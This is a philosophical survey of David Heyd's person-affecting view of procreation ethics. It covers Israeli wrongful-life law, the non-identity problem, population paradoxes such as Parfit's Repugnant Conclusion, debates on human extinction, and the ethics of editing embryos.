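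The 1986 judgment gave lower courts no agreed test, and they applied it inconsistently. In *Hammer*, seven judges of the Supreme Court of Israel abolished the child's claim. They held that a court cannot find damage by comparing a disabled life with no life. They also held that a court cannot say the doctor caused the disability, because good medical advice would not have produced a healthy version of the same child. The judges kept the parents' claim and widened it to cover the extra costs of care, for the child's whole life if the child remains dependent. Parents can also recover compensation for their mental suffering and, in some cases, for the loss of their right to make an informed choice.

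The result is close to what Heyd's theory recommends, because the money for the child's care now depends on a loss to people who existed before the child did. But the court also held, on moral grounds, that life has inherent value, which disability does not reduce, and that the law should not treat such a life as damage. Heyd does not share this reasoning, because he thinks life has value only for beings who value it.

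Society may be a better claimant than the parents, because under Heyd's proposal the money would not pass through the parents. The Israel Bar Association warned the court that a child without a claim of its own could be left with nothing if the parents spent the money badly or gave the child up for adoption. A public commission led by a former judge, Eliyahu Mazza, recommended a law allowing courts to direct how parents use the compensation, and the judges supported this.

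### Rights, attitudes and the distant future

By 2009 Heyd said he was willing to "bite the bullet" and accept the counterintuitive results of his view. David Boonin also accepts a counterintuitive conclusion in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014), which Kershnar (2015) called the best work on the topic. In one of Boonin's two main cases, a woman named Wilma conceives a child who will be incurably blind, although if she had waited a short time she would have had a different child who could see. Boonin argues that all the proposed explanations of why she acts wrongly fail. He therefore accepts that she does nothing wrong, and tries to show that this is less implausible than it seems.

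Heyd tries to keep the common judgement about such a woman by explaining it differently. He imagines two couples who each conceive a seriously ill child. The first couple have a permanent genetic condition and could not have had a healthy child, while the second could have had one by waiting a year. The children suffer equally, yet we sympathise with the first couple and condemn the second. Heyd infers that we are judging the parents. But Parfit can explain the difference just as easily, since only the second couple could have had a child with a better life.

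Heyd's companion example is harder for Parfit. Suppose someone tells the fourteen-year-old that, instead of waiting to have a child, she could let a more mature woman have one in her place. That sounds absurd, even though a different child would get the better start in either case. Heyd thinks the two proposals differ only in what they offer the girl, who can still become a mother if she waits. Parfit could agree that her wish to be a mother matters and still hold that the children's lives matter too.

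Wasserman also focuses on the parents. He argues from the duties of the parental role that people may choose to have a child with a disability, even when they could have had a healthy one, so long as their reasons include that child's own good. Heyd welcomes the argument but emphasizes the parents' character. The child matters more in Wasserman's version, because parents who meet his condition must already be considering the child's good when they decide to conceive.

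Other philosophers appeal to rights, which people can violate without making anyone worse off. James Woodward's example is an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies, so the refusal saves his life, but it still violates his rights. Similarly, the fourteen-year-old might violate her child's rights even though its life is worth living. Heyd replies that the airline insults an identifiable person, whereas the girl's child is still only a possible person when she decides. Yet he allows that a baby-food company can wrong a child conceived after it tins the food, so a wrong cannot require a victim who is identifiable at the time of the act. The girl's child differs from both victims in that it would not have existed without her decision, and Woodward asks whether this matters when the complaint is about rights.

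Jeffrey Reiman and Rahul Kumar use the idea of a social contract. Reiman holds that future people have rights whichever individuals they turn out to be, because people choosing fair principles would not know which individuals they were. Heyd objects that nobody would agree to a principle under which someone else was born in their place. Kumar argues that we can wrong a child without harming it, by failing to respect it as a type of person. Heyd answers that a wrong either affects a particular victim, in which case the non-identity problem returns, or concerns only the character of the person who acts.

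Parfit tried again to find a middle way between personal and impersonal value with the idea of a "general person", a group of possible people, one of whom will become actual. "The girl's child" could then refer to such a group. In *Parfit on the non-identity problem, again* (2014), Heyd argues that the attempt fails and that we still face a stark choice between the two kinds of value.

Sackris accepts Heyd's theory for parents who choose their children's genes, but not for decisions about the distant future. Heyd observed that people get used to changes in their environment, as they did to motor traffic. Sackris fears that the same reasoning would excuse the Risky Policy because people would get used to dying at forty. He proposes a change that keeps the theory person-affecting. People alive today value a life long enough to finish their projects and know their descendants, and they teach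 their children to value it too. If they choose the Risky Policy, they reject a value they claim to hold, and we can blame them for that without saying that they harm future people.

This gives present people a reason that extends further into the future than concern for their grandchildren, but only if their values do too. Someone who loves a forest usually wants it to survive, whoever sees it later, but someone who values a long life may want one only for themselves and the people they know. Sackris does not show that such a person rejects any of their own values by choosing the Risky Policy.

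## How many people to create, and of what kind

A woman who waits for her rubella to pass before conceiving has one child instead of another, but when a decision changes the size of a population, one outcome includes extra people who don't take anyone's place. For example, a million people might exist whatever their government decides, and live at a welfare level of 10, where any level above zero is a life worth living. The government could add 500,000 people at level 8, but sharing resources with them would lower the original million to level 9.

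Total utilitarianism favours the addition because total welfare rises from 10 million to 13 million, but average utilitarianism opposes it because average welfare falls from 10 to about 8.7.

Both rules have consequences that few people accept. If only the total matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and very happy one. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in part four of *Reasons and Persons*. The average rule avoids it, but implies that very happy people should not have children who would be slightly less happy than they are. It also makes the case for having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

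Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads to the Repugnant Conclusion by small steps. It begins with a million people at welfare level 10. Another million are added at level 4, and the two groups have no contact, like Europeans and Native Americans before 1492. The addition seems to make things no worse, because it harms nobody and the new lives are worth living. Then everyone is brought to level 8, which raises the average from 7 and removes the inequality. So a population of two million at 8 seems no worse than one million at 10, and repeating these steps produces larger populations at levels closer and closer to zero.

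### Why Heyd thinks the paradoxes disappear

In the example of the 500,000 newcomers, Heyd would count only the effect on the actual million, not the newcomers' own 4 million units of welfare. Each of the million loses one unit, which he would weigh against whatever they gain from the newcomers or value in having them, such as extra workers or the future of their nation. If their new level of 9 already includes all of that, they should not add anyone. If the newcomers instead raised the million to 11 while living at level 1 themselves, Heyd would permit the addition, although the average would fall to about 7.7.

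Heyd does not object to adding up welfare as such. If a boat can rescue either five people on one island or one person on another, a person-affecting view can favour the five, because all six exist and have something to lose. Creating five people instead of one is different, because none of them exists yet to be rescued.

Heyd removes actual people from the comparison by imagining generations that never meet, each dying as the next is born. Choosing between a large, poor generation and a small, rich one then means choosing between two sets of potential people. Neither option is better for anyone, so totals, averages and degrees of equality give no reason to prefer one, and the paradox does not arise. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) reaches a similar result on practical grounds, arguing that maximising welfare across possible people makes no sense for families or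 states, whose members have to divide resources among themselves.

A weaker form of the paradox remains when the first million already exist. Adding a separate million at 4 does not make them worse off, so Heyd permits it. But the newcomers are then actual people too, and fairness may require the first million to drop to 8 for their sake. If the first million had foreseen this, they would have had good reason to refuse the addition. Heyd can accept this because he does not think a single ranking of outcomes holds regardless of who exists. The drawback is that two acceptable steps can lead to a result that the people at the start were right to avoid.

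### No best number

Demographers and economists have long tried to work out the optimum size of a population. Heyd thinks no such number exists in the abstract, because an optimum must be best for somebody, and potential people gain nothing by coming to exist in a world of the right size. He also argues that we cannot say crowding has made us worse off than earlier generations, because many of us would not exist if the population had stayed small.

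He also argues that changing the number of people changes what they need and want. Overeating does not change how many calories a healthy diet contains, but people in a crowded country may invent better transport or come to care less about travelling. This argument is weaker, because people adapt to crowded roads much more easily than to hunger, and they still need water however their tastes change.

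Heyd accepts that a population can have an optimal size relative to a purpose. Plato, for example, gave his ideal state 5,040 households because every whole number from one to ten divides 5,040, which would help keep the distribution of land fixed. A city can have such a purpose, but Heyd doubts that humanity as a whole has one.

Governments still have to plan, because many future people are actual for them. Suppose a country decides that half its present population would be best. It could ask each couple to have one child, or spread the reduction over many generations by asking for slightly fewer than two. The slower plan puts part of the burden on later generations, who never agreed to the target and may not want it.

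Couples also face a coordination problem. A couple may be willing to stop at one child if everyone else does, but see no point in holding back alone. Heyd thinks the state can secure this cooperation, and prefers taxes, incentives and education to forced sterilisation or criminal penalties. Maskin sees the same difficulty in Dasgupta's model. If each family decides for itself and cares most about its own children, it gives too little weight to the burdens its children place on others, and the population grows larger than it would under a collective decision.

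Heyd's priority for actual people also gives him an answer to Hardin's argument against food aid. Even if Hardin is right that aid now will lead to more starvation later, the babies starving now already exist, while those who may starve later are only potential people.

### Singer and Dasgupta

Peter Singer tried to compare populations by number without asking who the people would be. Suppose a million people will exist at some future date whatever we do, and we are thinking of adding more. Because of the non-identity problem, nobody alive afterwards could say that the addition made them worse off. Singer therefore proposed that if P people would have lived at an average level of welfare A, it is wrong to add others unless some group of P people in the enlarged population lives at A or better. For example, if the million would have averaged more than 9, the rule forbids adding 500,000 people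 when this would leave the best-off million at only 9.

Heyd objects that the best-off group might consist entirely of newcomers. Suppose a million people would have lived at a welfare level of 10, and we add a million others who live at 10 while the first million sink to 5. Singer's rule allows this because a million people are still at 10, although the people who were coming anyway have lost half their welfare. Suppose those people are the children of Nigerian parents whose family size we cannot control, and the newcomers are Canadians. The Canadians' happiness does nothing for the Nigerians. Heyd concludes that planners must ask "numbers of whom?" and need some description of the people they are protecting. The objection is good, but it relies on a description such as "the children of these parents", and in 2009 Heyd denied that types of people can have interests.

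Dasgupta gives possible people some weight. In 1969 he had wanted to maximise the discounted welfare of all generations. Dasgupta (1997), in *Population, consumption and resources*, blamed the failures of both average and total utilitarianism largely on a defective idea of personhood. His 1988 article discussed a couple who would each have a welfare of 40 without a child. With a child, one parent would have 30, the other 45 and the child 15. Dasgupta counted the parents' welfare double, which gives 160 for staying childless and 165 for having the child. Heyd counts only the parents' welfare, which gives 80 for staying childless and 75 for having the child.

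Dasgupta gave actual and potential people unequal weights because he thought actual people have goods that make them want to go on living, while potential people have only goods that depend on their being alive. Heyd replies that the pleasure of a morning cappuccino is good only for someone who exists to drink it, so it is no reason to create a person who would enjoy it.

In *Birth and Death* (2016), Dasgupta developed the idea into what he calls Generation-Relative Utilitarianism. DesRoches, in the review *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, explains that the theory models the decision on that of a potential parent. The parent gives a possible child less weight than existing people, but knows that they will want to share resources equally with the child once it is born. This leads to a smaller population and a higher standard of living than total utilitarianism recommends. Leaving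 equal sharing aside, in the example of the 500,000 newcomers, their 4 million units outweigh the others' loss of 1 million if the newcomers' weight is above one quarter. Total utilitarianism sets that weight at one, and Heyd in effect sets it at zero.

Critics called Dasgupta's theory incoherent because the ranking of outcomes changes when the child is born and gains full weight. Dasgupta answers that this is a fault only if we expect to rank outcomes "from nowhere" instead of from the situation of the people choosing. Heyd needs much the same answer for his own theory. He accused the 1988 version of Dasgupta's theory of conceding to impersonal value, but the theory can give reduced weight to what is good *for* the child. Unlike Heyd's theory, it also gives parents a reason, for the child's sake, not to create a miserable life. Dasgupta's difficulty is explaining why the weight should be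 one half, or any other particular fraction.

Dasgupta and Maskin also differ over the Repugnant Conclusion. Dasgupta finds it less repugnant than Parfit did, because a life with welfare above zero is by definition good. Maskin accepts the logic but says that parents want their children's lives to be *really* good, and might have children only if the children's welfare would exceed some higher level. On Heyd's view, this wish is a perfectly good reason as long as it is the parents' own.

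### If everyone stopped having children

Heyd's theory implies that if everyone freely decided to have no children, they would not wrong the generations that never came to exist. He accepts this and holds that choosing to continue the human race is no more rational than choosing to end it.

The permission to stop having children is limited because doing so could wrong actual people. The youngest people alive when births stopped would grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them. People who wanted children but gave in to pressure not to have them would also have a complaint. Heyd thinks the horror of extinction comes mostly from what the last generation would suffer, and that human beings as we know them would never agree to extinction.

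Heyd relies here on the fact that generations overlap. He asks us to imagine that parents die when their child is born, and that they have already lost money, a career or their health by having the child. He doubts that anyone would still want children. In surveys, people said they wanted children for companionship, security in old age, status or fun, not for the good of the future child. Because people also want to see their children have children, their concern extends to three or four generations.

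Parental sympathy does not reliably extend to distant generations. Heyd concedes that it would not rule out a policy that helped the next two generations and endangered later ones. His last chapter also complicates the thought experiment, because he argues there that people have children partly to extend themselves beyond death, which he calls vicarious immortality. If so, some people would have reason to want a child they would never meet.

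The same chapter suggests that without successors people would see little point in scientific research, restoring works of art or political activity. Samuel Scheffler centred *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) on this idea, imagining that humanity has become infertile but everyone alive lives out a normal life. In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters summarise his view that extinction would greatly reduce our ability to lead lives rich in value. Scheffler also inferred that people care more about future generations than about present ones, since they accept that everyone now alive will die but regard a world without successors as a catastrophe. The infertility case does not support that comparison, because everyone now alive dies in it too, and the catastrophe may be the two losses combined.

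In his later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from what we already value, not from a duty to promote the good. Heyd could accept nearly all of this. Greaves, in her review of the book, argues for the impersonal view instead. She takes 10¹⁶ as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people will live if humanity avoids early extinction. On that estimate, raising the risk of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent means an expected loss of a billion lives, which she considers roughly as bad as an event that kills a tenth of the population over the next century.

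Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque", with so much at stake, to preserve humanity because it makes our own lives feel worthwhile. Scheffler rejects that reading and says we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that this either describes what we care about without justifying it or assumes that future people matter anyway.

Her reply is more damaging to Heyd than to Scheffler, because Heyd denies that any further justification exists. He would answer that the 10¹⁶ people lose nothing if they never live, so her calculation persuades only someone who already accepts impersonal value. But on his view, a generation that did not care about having successors would make no mistake, and facts about human motives show only that such a generation is unlikely.

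### Identity in layers

Heyd treats a person's identity as forming gradually, like a tree whose branches become the stems of further branches. Genes come first, then early upbringing, then beliefs and loyalties. A trait is potential while it depends on someone's choice, and actual once it is fixed or bound to develop. The fixed traits form a core, and other people may add to it only in ways that respect the interests it already contains. The traits that matter are those the person would regard as essential to who they are.

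Heyd's clearest example is religious upbringing. A newborn has no religious identity, so it has no right to grow up Jewish or Christian, and the parents may choose. Once they have raised the child as a Christian, they owe it a suitable Christian education, and converting it at the age of ten would violate its autonomy. Heyd denies that the original choice is paternalistic, because paternalism overrides someone's wishes for their own good, and here the parents are creating the wishes.

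This gives parents great power in the early years. On this account, parents who teach a daughter from infancy to want only obedience have given her an identity that others must respect. Heyd's safeguard is that children probably have inborn capacities, such as curiosity and critical thinking, that already require autonomy. But he admits he has no theory of what belongs to the core, so the safeguard depends on the evidence about human nature.

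Before conception there is no core, so parents who could assemble a child's genes from scratch, as in Robert Nozick's imaginary "genetic supermarket", would owe the child nothing in choosing them. Only their own tastes, the price and the effects on other people would limit their choice. Heyd expects their tastes to restrain them, because people want children similar enough to themselves to count as their own.

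An embryo is different because part of its identity is already fixed. Removing a disease gene from an embryo can therefore be good for the person the embryo will become, and Heyd thinks such treatment could become a duty. He even allows that a child might sue for not having received it. The duty would extend to improvements that suit the embryo's existing traits, but not to changes that would replace its identity. Heyd says he would still have been himself with different eyes, but not if his parents had changed his sex just after conception.

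Yet Heyd also says we may change an embryo's sex, because the adult would identify with the new sex and not regret the decision. If later approval is enough, parents may also engineer a contented slave. Heyd partly accepts this, since he doubts that an embryo has any fixed trait that would rule it out.

### Editing an embryo or choosing another child

The duty to treat an embryo, as Heyd describes it, depends on the same child existing without the treatment. Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, argues that this will rarely be true in the foreseeable future. Editing does not always reach every cell, and it can cause unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. Doctors will therefore probably edit several embryos, test them and implant the best. If the parents had decided against editing, they would probably have conceived at another time and from a different sperm, or implanted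 a different embryo. In that case, editing would determine which child is born without benefiting anyone.

Sparrow also discusses an argument by Tom Douglas and Katrien Devolder about a couple who already have an embryo with a genetic disorder. If the disorder is serious, the couple would probably discard the embryo if they could not edit it, so editing does not make an otherwise sick child healthy. If the disorder is mild, they might implant the embryo anyway, and editing then benefits the child. The reason to edit for the child's sake is therefore stronger for mild disorders than for serious ones.

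Heyd's account has a gap. An embryo in a laboratory has a fixed genome, but it will become a person only if the couple decide to implant it. By Heyd's own test, that person is still potential, however many traits the embryo already has. On his account, the duty to remove a harmful gene can therefore begin only once the couple have committed themselves to that embryo, which excludes most of the cases Sparrow describes.

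Sparrow thinks it is in some ways fortunate that editing rarely changes a particular person. If it did, failing to improve a child could count as harming the child, and the law might force parents to edit. In a racist and sexist society, a duty to give the child the best prospects would favour white boys. Heyd's duty raises the same worry where it applies, because he tells parents to treat the society their child will live in as part of the child's core identity and to choose traits that suit that society.

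Gregg (2022) rejects Sparrow's starting point in *The Person-Affecting/Identity-Affecting Distinction*. He cites research in which many people considered memory, personality and moral character more important to identity than biological traits. He argues that parents choosing an embryo probably think about "their child", not about one possible person instead of another. He would judge editing partly by what the future person would probably accept, such as correcting a severe cognitive disability that would prevent them from making their own decisions.

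Gregg's evidence does not undermine Sparrow's comparison, because how parents think does not determine whether a particular child is better off. It matters more for Heyd, whose layered account defines identity partly by what people consider essential to themselves. By that standard, a religious conversion may change someone more deeply than repairing a gene would. But two untreated embryos have no memories or life stories to distinguish them, so Heyd must rely on the egg and sperm each came from to say which child a couple would have had.
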